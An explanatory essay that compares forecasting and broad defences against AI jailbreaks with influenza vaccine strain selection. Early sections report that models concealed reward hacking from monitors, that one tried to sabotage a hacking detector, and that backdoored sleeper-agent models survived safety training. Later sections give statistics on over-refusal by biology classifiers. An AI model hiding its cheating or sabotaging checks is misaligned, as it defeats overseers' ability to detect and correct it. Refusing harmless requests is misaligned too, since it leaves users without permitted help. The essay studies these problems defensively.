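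### When training selects among a model's own behaviours

Developers also patch model behaviour that arises without an attacker. A common problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the test that grades its code. If the developer penalises the cheating that a monitor catches, training may favour honest work, or it may favour cheating that the monitor misses. This selection acts on the model's own behaviours, so a way around the patch can emerge without an outsider searching for it.

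Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when concealment wins. In his mathematical model, a successful task earns a reward of 1. Cheating costs *k*, and hiding it costs a further *c*. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*₀ and hidden cheating with the lower probability *d*ₖ, and the agent loses the reward whenever the monitor catches it. On average, open cheating therefore pays 1 − *d*₀ − *k* and hidden cheating pays 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*. Hidden cheating pays more whenever

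*d*₀ − *d*ₖ > *c*.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of hidden cheating. Suppose also that, measured in units of reward, cheating takes 0.05 of effort, hiding it takes another 0.05, and honest work takes 0.20. Under the penalty, the expected reward minus effort is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.70 for hidden cheating. Honest work yields 0.80 on a task that the agent is sure it can solve, so the penalty restores honesty there. But if the agent thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that a task is impossible, hidden cheating yields more. On a task that really is impossible, the monitor would have to catch over 90% of hidden cheating to make giving up the better choice.

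A patch of this kind may seem to work at first, because hidden cheating starts out rare and takes time to spread through training. Hochberg finds two alternatives that don't always favour concealment. The developer can remove the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flawed test. Or it can keep the penalty and also reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example above, that reward would have to exceed 0.70. A filter outside the model doesn't create the same problem, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

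*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that break safety rules to complete a task. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't solve the problem, because further training can also make the agent better at evading them. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither shows how often real training meets its conditions.

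### The accidental penalty in a Gemini training run

The best recent evidence comes from a mistake at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

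Over the run, the model used terms associated with reward hacking 61% less often in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which can become more common during training anyway. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. But the result agrees with an earlier experiment that Hochberg describes, in which researchers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, the penalised model still cheated but no longer revealed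 its intent.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a training error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward calculation and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure makes these models' written reasoning less reliable as evidence that they didn't learn to hide anything, though it doesn't prove that they did.

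### Sleeper Agents and later work

Concern that training can hide a problem goes back at least to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

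*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that accidental deception would be even harder to remove, because developers wouldn't know it was there. It would certainly be harder to find, but it might also be less firmly established than the behaviour Hubinger's team built in on purpose, and easier to train away.

A later paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code containing a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. With ordinary training, the model learned to misbehave when the trigger appeared. When the training prompts said the model was malicious only when an unusual token was present, it didn't learn to respond to the trigger. The researchers didn't have to know the trigger or which examples were harmful. But this method prevents a model from learning a hidden behaviour, whereas *Sleeper Agents* was about removing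 one that already existed.

A more worrying result came from models that learned to cheat in the coding tasks Anthropic uses to train Claude. As Hochberg recounts, these models also misbehaved in other ways, and in 12% of trials one tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Standard safety training made them behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when they worked as agents. The researchers had told the models how to cheat, but nobody had trained them to misbehave only when a trigger appeared.

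### Telling a smaller problem from a hidden one

An imperfect penalty can still reduce total cheating, just as the pneumococcal vaccine reduced disease even though types it didn't cover became more common. Health agencies could tell the vaccine was working because they counted cases from every type. But a developer that counts only the cheating its training monitor catches can't tell whether the total has fallen, and the cheating that remains may be harder to correct.

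Suppose a model cheats openly 100 times before a patch, and the monitor catches 90 of those cases. After the patch it cheats 60 times, always in a hidden way that the monitor catches only 20% of the time. Total cheating has fallen by 40%, but undetected cases have risen from 10 to 48. If the developer corrects detected cases before they do damage, the patch has made things worse.

Hochberg proposes checking for this with a second monitor that the developer never uses in training or in choosing which version to release. Suppose the second monitor also catches 90% of open cheating, but 60% of hidden cheating. After the patch, the training monitor's count falls from 90 to 12, a drop of 87%, while the second monitor's count falls from 90 to 36, a drop of 60%. If the model had cheated less but still openly, both counts would have fallen by the same proportion. The test needs a second monitor that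 is better than the training monitor at catching hidden cheating, and the test could miss a form of cheating that both monitors overlook.

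## Whether the next variant can be forecast

Most of the defences described so far respond to attacks that somebody has already tried. A developer who could predict the next technique could block it before anyone used it. Influenza is a good guide to how far prediction can go, because health authorities have chosen vaccine strains in advance for decades and can see each season how well they chose.

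### Choosing influenza vaccine strains

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends strains for the next influenza vaccine twice a year, once for each hemisphere. ESWI's *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition*, a notice from a European group of influenza specialists, describes a four-day meeting at which experts review data from a worldwide network of laboratories. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024) counts about 40,000 genetic sequences of human influenza a year and about 370,000 reported cases from 122 countries and territories.

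Laboratories also compare how the immune system recognizes different strains. They infect ferrets that have never had influenza with one strain, take serum (the part of the blood that contains antibodies), and repeatedly halve its concentration to find how far they can dilute it before it stops working against each strain they test. If the serum works against the original strain at dilutions up to 1 in 1,280, but against a newer strain only up to 1 in 160, the difference is eightfold.

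Manufacturers grow most influenza vaccines in chicken eggs, which takes six to eight months. WHO therefore has to choose the vaccine viruses about 12 months before the season peaks, and it can pick only one for each type of influenza. The choice is hardest for H3N2, the type that evolves fastest (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025, *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*). Its main surface protein gains three or four changes a year, which can be enough to make next winter's viruses look different to the immune system.

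*Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* (Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) cites an average effectiveness of 33% for the H3N2 part of the influenza vaccine between 2004 and 2015, compared with 61% for the H1N1 part. Poor forecasts are only one reason for the low H3N2 figure, since the vaccine virus can also change as it grows in eggs, and earlier infections affect how people respond to the vaccine. Still, *The challenges of vaccine strain selection* (Perofsky and Nelson, 2020) notes that influenza vaccines have the lowest and most variable performance of any vaccine licensed in the United States, despite decades of investment in surveillance.

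### Antigenic maps

In 2004, Derek Smith and colleagues made a table of thousands of serum tests easier to read by turning it into an antigenic map, which places strains close together if antibodies against one also recognise the other. According to *A Complex Dance*, a review of methods for studying influenza immunity, they used tests of 79 ferret sera against 273 viruses from 35 years of surveillance. Each unit of distance on the map represents a twofold difference in the serum test, so strains three units apart differ eightfold.

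The H3N2 viruses on the map fall into eleven clusters between 1968 and 2003. *Predicting influenza antigenicity from Hemagglutintin sequence data* compares this pattern with the viruses' genes and finds that genetic change looks fairly continuous, while antigenic change comes more in jumps. Two closely related strains can therefore look quite different to the immune system.

The distances are estimates and depend partly on the mapping method. *A Computational Framework for Influenza Antigenic Cartography* applied another method to the same data and found a similar overall trend but shorter distances. No independent measurement showed which map was more accurate.

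Serum tests are slow, so some researchers train programs to estimate antigenic differences from genetic sequences. These estimates are meant to help laboratories decide which viruses to test first. One such program clearly separated all eleven historical clusters, but recognising known clusters is easier than predicting a new one. *FluEvoFormer*, which presents a recent forecasting model, recommends using such models to support laboratory tests, not replace them.

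### Predicting which strains will grow

An antigenic map shows how strains differ, but not which of them will spread. In 2014, Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that predicts each strain's share of infections a year ahead. It multiplies the strain's present share by *e* (about 2.718) to the power of its fitness, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

future share of strain *i* = *x*ᵢ*e*^(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*e*^(*f*ⱼ)

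Here *x* is a strain's present share and *f* is its fitness. Suppose one strain has a share of 20% and a fitness of 1.5, and the others have a fitness of zero. Before rescaling, the first strain has 0.20 × *e*^1.5, or about 0.90, and the others together still have 0.80. Dividing by the total of 1.70 gives the first strain a new share of about 53%.

The difficult part is estimating a strain's fitness before it has spread. Łuksza and Lässig raised their estimate for changes in a strain's epitopes, because these help the virus avoid existing immunity, and lowered it for changes elsewhere, because these are more likely to damage the virus.

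The formula also cannot predict the arrival of a strain that nobody has seen. It multiplies existing shares, so a strain with a share of zero stays at zero. It can only predict which of today's strains will do well.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Forecasts of whether a group of influenza strains will grow or shrink have been fairly accurate. *The effects of a deleterious mutation load on patterns of influenza* puts the 2014 model's accuracy at 93% for groups that grew and 76% for groups that declined. *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* describes a method that was about as accurate, though it uses only the branching of the viruses' family tree and no special knowledge of influenza.

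Predicting how much a group will grow is harder. Huddleston and Bedford tested forecasts for H3N2 using data from 2005 to 2019. The table shows the forecast errors, in percentage points, for groups that started with a share of at least 10%. The tests included realistic delays in reporting sequences.

| Forecast made | Average error | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ahead | 20 | 12 | 78 |
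| 9 months ahead | 19 | 12 | 79 |
| 6 months ahead | 15 | 12 | 75 |
| 3 months ahead | 10 | 7 | 50 |

With an average error of 20 points, a variant predicted to reach a 40% share could easily reach 20% or 60% instead. Forecasts three months ahead are about twice as accurate, but current vaccines take too long to make for anyone to use those forecasts. Newer mRNA vaccines might let WHO choose strains six months ahead. Faster reporting would help less. When Huddleston and Bedford cut the average delay in reporting sequences from three months to one, the 12-month forecasts did not improve.

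A forecast should at least do better than assuming that nothing will change. Huddleston and colleagues compared several models with that assumption. The model that did best during development beat it in 18 of 23 test periods, but in only four of eight later periods that the researchers had set aside. Models that included serum tests held up better, and one that used only those tests beat the assumption in seven of the eight. The ranking could easily change with so few periods, but it favours measuring how the immune system responds to strains over relying on genes alone.

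One model in the same study relied on a list of 49 places in the surface protein where changes had helped the virus up to 2005. It predicted well until about then and poorly afterwards. The researchers suspect that part of its early success came from "borrowing from the future", because the list drew on data from the years the model was supposed to predict. Anyone who tests a jailbreak forecast on past attacks could make the same mistake.

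*Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* reports a less encouraging result. A widely used measure of a strain's recent growth did not seem to help predict whether a particular mutation would take over. The measure had seemed useful in earlier work, which tested whether it could pick a present strain that resembled the future population. That task is easier and closer to what a vaccine maker needs.

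### The missed strain of 2025–26

In February 2025, WHO chose the strains for the 2025–26 northern winter flu vaccine. A new branch of H3N2, called subclade K, then spread around the world. SciLifeLab's *Influenza subclade K*, a page from a Swedish research centre, says that scientists first identified it after WHO had made its choice. The 2014 formula works by multiplying a strain's current share, so it could not have predicted subclade K's rise from the data available in February, when the subclade did not yet have a share.

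Surveillance found before winter that the flu vaccine was mismatched to subclade K, but by then it was too late to change the vaccine. *With an absent CDC and mismatched 'subclade K' flu strain*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Canadian researchers warned of the mismatch early in the season, drawing on reports from Japan and the United Kingdom. Subclade K dominated the start of the season in England, and *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness* (2025) reports that serum from ferrets infected with the vaccine strains reacted less well to it.

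The vaccine still gave useful protection. CHEST Physician's *While still elevated, early 2026 data show US influenza A cases stabilizing* gives early British estimates of 72% to 75% protection against emergency visits and hospital admissions in children, and 32% to 39% in adults. Most of the children had received a nasal spray rather than an injection, so age may not explain the whole difference. *Antibodies Elicited by the 2025-2026 Influenza Vaccine* (2026) reports that in many people the vaccine produced antibodies that recognised subclade K well, which helps explain why it still worked despite the mismatch.

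WHO failed to predict the strain that mattered most, but the vaccine kept much of its effectiveness because the immune response it produced extended beyond the strains WHO had forecast. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (February 2026) replaced the vaccine's H3N2 strain with one from subclade K for the following winter.

### A dated record of jailbreaks

To forecast jailbreaks in the same way, developers would need to know which attacks people are using, how similar those attacks are, and how successful each is. Researchers have published some information on each, but much less than influenza forecasters have.

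The closest thing to influenza surveillance for jailbreaks is *JailbreaksOverTime*, a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. Julien Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining the detector every week on new prompts that it had itself labelled as jailbreaks or harmless reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Having people label all the new prompts did no better. In this collection, recent jailbreaks were therefore a very good guide to the following week's.

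However, some of that stability comes from how the researchers built the collection. About 3,000 of the 3,900 examples reuse only 76 jailbreaks from one website, each time with a different harmful request. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. They expect weekly retraining to fail when a completely new technique appears, because the detector would label the attack as harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

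For that reason, they added a second system that ignores what a prompt looks like. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the system checks whether the same framing also makes a model answer other harmful requests. The second system missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%), but it caught some unfamiliar kinds that the retrained detector missed. It works more like an early warning than a forecast, because somebody has to use an attack before the system can catch it.

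Real user traffic would be a much better source, but privacy restrictions prevented Piet and colleagues from using it. Privacy is less of an obstacle for influenza laboratories because the data they share through a common database are viral genetic sequences rather than private conversations. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but outside researchers can't use those private exchanges to test a forecast.

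Even a large shared database can lead to poor forecasts if its samples are unrepresentative. Huddleston and Bedford point out that the influenza database has too many samples from North America and Europe and too few from Asia and Africa, although new H3N2 epidemics often start in East and Southeast Asia. A model can therefore miss a successful strain while it is confined to a region with few samples. Collections of jailbreaks probably have a similar gap, because researchers can easily copy public posts but rarely see what private groups use.

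Reports from professional testers fill part of that gap. Zhu and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax using 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bounty programme or government institutes. These are probably closer to what a skilled attacker would use than the attacks in academic papers, but they include only those that somebody chose to report.

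### Measuring similarity and success

Nobody seems to have published an antigenic map for jailbreaks. Similarity in wording is a poor substitute for one, just as genetic similarity is for influenza. Light rewording can get a blocked jailbreak working again, as it did on GPT-3.5, so a safeguard can respond very differently to two prompts that read almost the same. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, also found that different attack methods exploit different prompt features, which makes it harder to place all attacks on one scale.

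The nearest published work measures similarity between models, not between attacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) treats two models as similar if they tend to group the same inputs together internally. Its hypothesis is that a jailbreak is more likely to work on both models if they are similar in this way. The researchers chose the setting of their measure that best predicted which jailbreaks transferred, so the measure may be somewhat less accurate on new data.

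*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares models by how they behave and tests whether defences (instructions or examples) that protect one model also protect others. Choosing defences for a few representative models gave most of the benefit of choosing one for every model separately. Both studies could help a company judge whether a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model threatens its own, but neither predicts what the next jailbreak will look like.

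Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for a virus, which succeeds when its share of infections grows. A jailbreak may get past a safeguard often, leave the model's answers intact, or become popular, and these don't always go together. In Shen and colleagues' data, the large, long-lived families of jailbreaks worked only slightly more often than the small ones, so a forecast that used success rate to measure fitness would have missed most of the difference in how long they lasted. The website votes used in *JailbreaksOverTime* measure popularity more directly, but they come from one group of enthusiasts.

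### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Another kind of forecast estimates how often a model will fail when far more people use it. A developer may test a thousand prompts before release, but a popular model answers billions of requests, so a failure that never appears in testing can still appear in use.

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and estimate it even for prompts that have never produced one. They then look at how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

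Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Riskiest prompt works about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1,000,000 tries |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 tries |
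| 10,000 | 2.67 | 460 tries |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 60 tries |

The last two rows are forecasts. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to set a precise limit. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous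 than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model too early.

Most of these tests measured the chance of producing one particular harmful text, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

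They also found that total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky, because small chances add up over many prompts. A developer who looked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, estimating the risk of each prompt in a test set and then calculating the chance that a larger set of unseen prompts will include one above a chosen danger level. The researchers used 309 questions with 25 rewordings of each, putting 30% of the prompts in the test set and treating the rest as real use. The estimates worked well for the unseen prompts, but these were versions of the same 309 questions, so the result shows little about unfamiliar attacks.

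Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model, but they did not test this. Their comparisons also involved at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, far fewer than in real use. Like the influenza formula, the forecasts start from what already exists, so they are most useful for estimating how often known kinds of attack will succeed at a larger scale.

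### Do new jailbreaks reuse old ideas?

A basic objection to forecasting jailbreaks at all is that attackers can borrow ideas from any field, so nobody can list the possible new attacks or measure how often each kind will occur. Biologists, by contrast, can measure a virus's mutation spectrum, which is how often each kind of copying error occurs, and this gives them a rough idea of which variants could appear soon.

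People usually reply that most attacks are less original than this suggests. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled the techniques in a set of jailbreak conversations and found more than one in most of them. Role play appeared in these combinations 331 times, more than any other technique. Some of the 28 jailbreaks in the study by Zhu and colleagues also combine several known strategies. The nine adversaries that researchers trained in turn against KataGo all used variations on one idea.

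*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) tests the reply most directly. Its hypothesis is that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. The researchers collected 32 attack papers published over about two years and used language models to extract the skills each attack relied on. They reduced these to a smaller dictionary of basic skills, then checked whether a later attack could be described as a combination of a few entries from earlier work. It usually could, and the descriptions became more accurate as the dictionary covered more skills.

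This is good evidence that published attacks build on one another, but academic researchers read and extend each other's work, so their attacks may be more alike than those of people working in secret. The language models that wrote the skill descriptions may also have made different attacks sound more similar than they are. *Guarding the Guardrails* has a related weakness, because people who label attacks from a prepared list of techniques tend to find techniques on the list. *JailbreaksOverTime* also cites earlier work which found that unseen jailbreaks often differ enough from existing ones to make detectors less accurate.

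Describing an attack afterwards is also much easier than predicting it. Fifty known techniques can form 1,225 different pairs and 19,600 different groups of three, before counting the many ways to word each one. A developer could know every technique used in the next jailbreak and still have little idea which combination will work. The dictionary is like a list of possible virus mutations without the fitness values that would show which variants will spread.

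The objection is therefore too strong for ordinary attacks. Most of next month's jailbreaks will probably reuse familiar techniques, and a developer who keeps a good record of recent attacks can prepare for many of them. But nobody has shown that they can predict which new technique will appear, or when. Influenza forecasters can't reliably predict new variants either, even though they have tens of thousands of sequences a year and the virus, unlike an attacker, cannot plan.

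## Defences that aim at many variants at once

The 2025–26 influenza vaccine still protected many people against subclade K, which WHO's forecast had missed. A broad defence, one that stops many different variants, can make up for a poor forecast. If it is broad enough, it also needs fewer updates, because it doesn't depend on guessing the next variant. But broad defences tend to be weaker against each variant or to block harmless things as well.

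### Two routes to breadth in biology

One approach is to target a part of the pathogen that can't easily change. Influenza's main surface protein has a head, which attaches to human cells, and a stem, which helps the virus get inside them. Most influenza antibodies bind to the head, which changes quickly. The stem changes much less, partly because many changes there would stop it from working. Some people have antibodies against the stem that work on many types of influenza. Biologists call an antibody broadly neutralising if it can block infection by many strains of a virus.

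The other approach is to vaccinate against many strains at once. In 2022, Claudia Arevalo, Scott Hensley and colleagues described an mRNA vaccine that encoded surface proteins from all 20 known subtypes and lineages of influenza A and B. It reduced illness and death in mice and ferrets, even when the virus differed from the strains in the vaccine.

Some vaccines combine the two ideas. In 2021, Raffael Nachbagauer and colleagues reported a trial of vaccines that kept the same stem but used unfamiliar heads, so that the immune system would respond mainly to the stem. Volunteers produced antibodies against the stem that lasted at least 18 months, but the trial was too small to show whether the antibodies prevented influenza.

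### Broad protection in human trials

Broadly neutralising antibodies have done less well in people than in the laboratory. Two trials enrolled about 4,600 people at risk of HIV and gave roughly two-thirds of them regular infusions of VRC01, an antibody against the site HIV uses to attach to cells, and the rest a placebo. In 2021, Lawrence Corey and colleagues reported that VRC01 did not significantly reduce infections overall. It prevented about 75% of infections with strains that were highly sensitive to it, but only about 30% of the strains in the trial regions were that sensitive. If it did nothing against the rest, it would have prevented about 23% of infections (0.75 × 0.30).

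An antibody against the influenza stem was similarly disappointing. In 2023, Vir Biotechnology reported a trial of its antibody VIR-2482 in about 3,000 adults. The highest dose reduced influenza A illness by about 16%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

A treatment aimed at a stable target can work if it is strong enough. In 2025, Cidara Therapeutics reported that one injection of a long-acting form of the influenza drug zanamivir, at the highest dose, reduced symptomatic influenza by 76% over 24 weeks. But the drug acts on a single site, so resistance may be more of a concern than with a vaccine that has many targets.

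Broad vaccines have also struggled. In 2020, the vaccine M-001, which combined several stable pieces of influenza proteins, failed to reduce influenza in a trial of more than 12,000 people. A newer candidate, OVX836, targets the nucleoprotein, a protein inside the virus that varies little between strains. Its developer, Osivax (2023), reported a preliminary sign of 84% protection against symptomatic influenza in an early trial that mainly examined safety and immune responses.

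The larger trial was much less encouraging. It compared OVX836 with a placebo at 16 European sites between September 2025 and May 2026, according to the registry ctis.eu. *Osivax reports phase 2b data for OVX836* (Pinching, 2026) gives an efficacy of 24% among 2,850 healthy adults, which was not statistically significant and was below Osivax's target of 50%.

The estimates for the two main types of influenza A were similar, at 27% for H3 and 25% for H1N1, in the winter when subclade K spread. A broad but weak vaccine would give results like these, though the figures are too uncertain to show that OVX836 works equally well against both types.

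Osivax plans to combine OVX836 with seasonal vaccines and expects to start the first study of the combination in late 2027. If OVX836 really prevents 24% of cases and the two vaccines work independently, adding it to a seasonal vaccine that prevents 40% of cases would raise protection to 54% (1 − 0.60 × 0.76). If a mismatch reduced the seasonal vaccine's protection to 20%, the combination would still prevent 39%. OVX836 would therefore add the most protection in years when the forecast was wrong.

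Vaccines for chosen strains are also improving. Shroff (2026), in *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*, reports 26.6% fewer cases among adults aged 50 and over than with a standard-dose vaccine. mFlusiva still depends on a forecast of which strains will spread, but because it is an mRNA vaccine, it could eventually use a later and more accurate forecast.

### Why broad vaccines have been slow to arrive

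The immune system responds most strongly to the head of the influenza protein, and a lifetime of infections reinforces that response through imprinting. A vaccine against the stem has to overcome this. Antibodies can't reach the nucleoprotein inside an intact virus, so a vaccine against it relies largely on immune cells that kill infected cells. These can shorten an illness, but they act only after infection has begun.

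Testing is also slow. Developers of ordinary influenza vaccines can measure a type of antibody that predicts protection fairly well. There is no equally well-established measure for stem antibodies or for the immune cells that recognise the nucleoprotein, so developers need large trials and a season with enough influenza to compare the groups. A trial in a single winter tests a vaccine only against the strains circulating then, so even a successful trial provides little evidence of how broad the protection is.

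Stable parts of a virus may also be less fixed than they look. Few people have strong immunity to the influenza stem, so variants with altered stems have had little advantage. That would change if a vaccine gave most people that immunity. Similarly, a feature shared by every known attack on AI safeguards may be one that attackers can't change, or one that they haven't yet had a reason to change.

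### Judging content instead of wording

An attacker can reword a jailbreak endlessly, but the model's answer is only useful if it contains the harmful information in some form. A classifier that recognises this information therefore has a more stable target than one that recognises known attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example.

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what a model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making restricted chemicals. A language model then generates examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. This method uses both biological routes to breadth, because it targets the content an attacker needs and trains on many forms of that content. If the rules change, Anthropic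 can generate new examples and retrain.

In an automated test, the first version of Anthropic's classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then offered rewards to people who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

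The 2026 version, Constitutional Classifiers++, checks requests and answers together and adds a probe of the model's internal states. As Claude processes text, it produces large sets of numbers that represent what it has read and written. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. Claude has already calculated the numbers, so the probe needs almost no extra computation.

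The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. This lets the first check be oversensitive without causing many refusals. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output.

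The table compares four systems that Anthropic tested on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as "high-risk" if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real requests refused |
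|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few high-risk attacks. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

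Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct if the baseline is the 0.38% it reported for the original classifiers. Compared with the retrained version in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused even less often. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of tests on the final system. The reward programme had also found none in the third system, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The automated method that the UK's AISI reported in February 2026 also produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Judging content has therefore made universal jailbreaks harder to find but has not eliminated them.

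A separate classifier can also compensate for gaps in a new model's own training. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests run before OpenAI released that model. With the separate biology classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused them under similar conditions. Versions with full safeguards, including the classifiers, refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off.

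### The price of a broad biology classifier

A low average rate of mistaken refusals can hide a high rate for a small group of users. If biology made up 1% of a model's traffic and accounted for every mistaken refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifier wrongly blocked 5% of biology requests. Mistaken refusals also become more common if a developer is more cautious about what to allow, as Anthropic was with Claude Fable 5.

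Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and might significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and useful research can look very similar. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic chose a very wide safety margin because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

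On 7 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. People could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

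Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no before-and-after figures for jailbreaks. Outsiders can see how much usefulness the change restored, but they can't tell whether, or by how much, it reduced protection.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures how other models handle both hazardous and harmless prompts. The test has 542 prompts written by experts. A model should refuse the hazardous ones for ordinary users and answer the harmless ones, which may be close to the boundary.

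| Model | Date in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7 | early November | about 80% | 97–99% |

Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1, refuses nearly everything hazardous but also a large share of harmless questions. Grok 4.7 does the reverse. Within a week, Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless prompts without answering noticeably more hazardous ones, which is good news. But the results don't show how either model responds when an attacker disguises a hazardous request, which is when a wide safety margin should help most.

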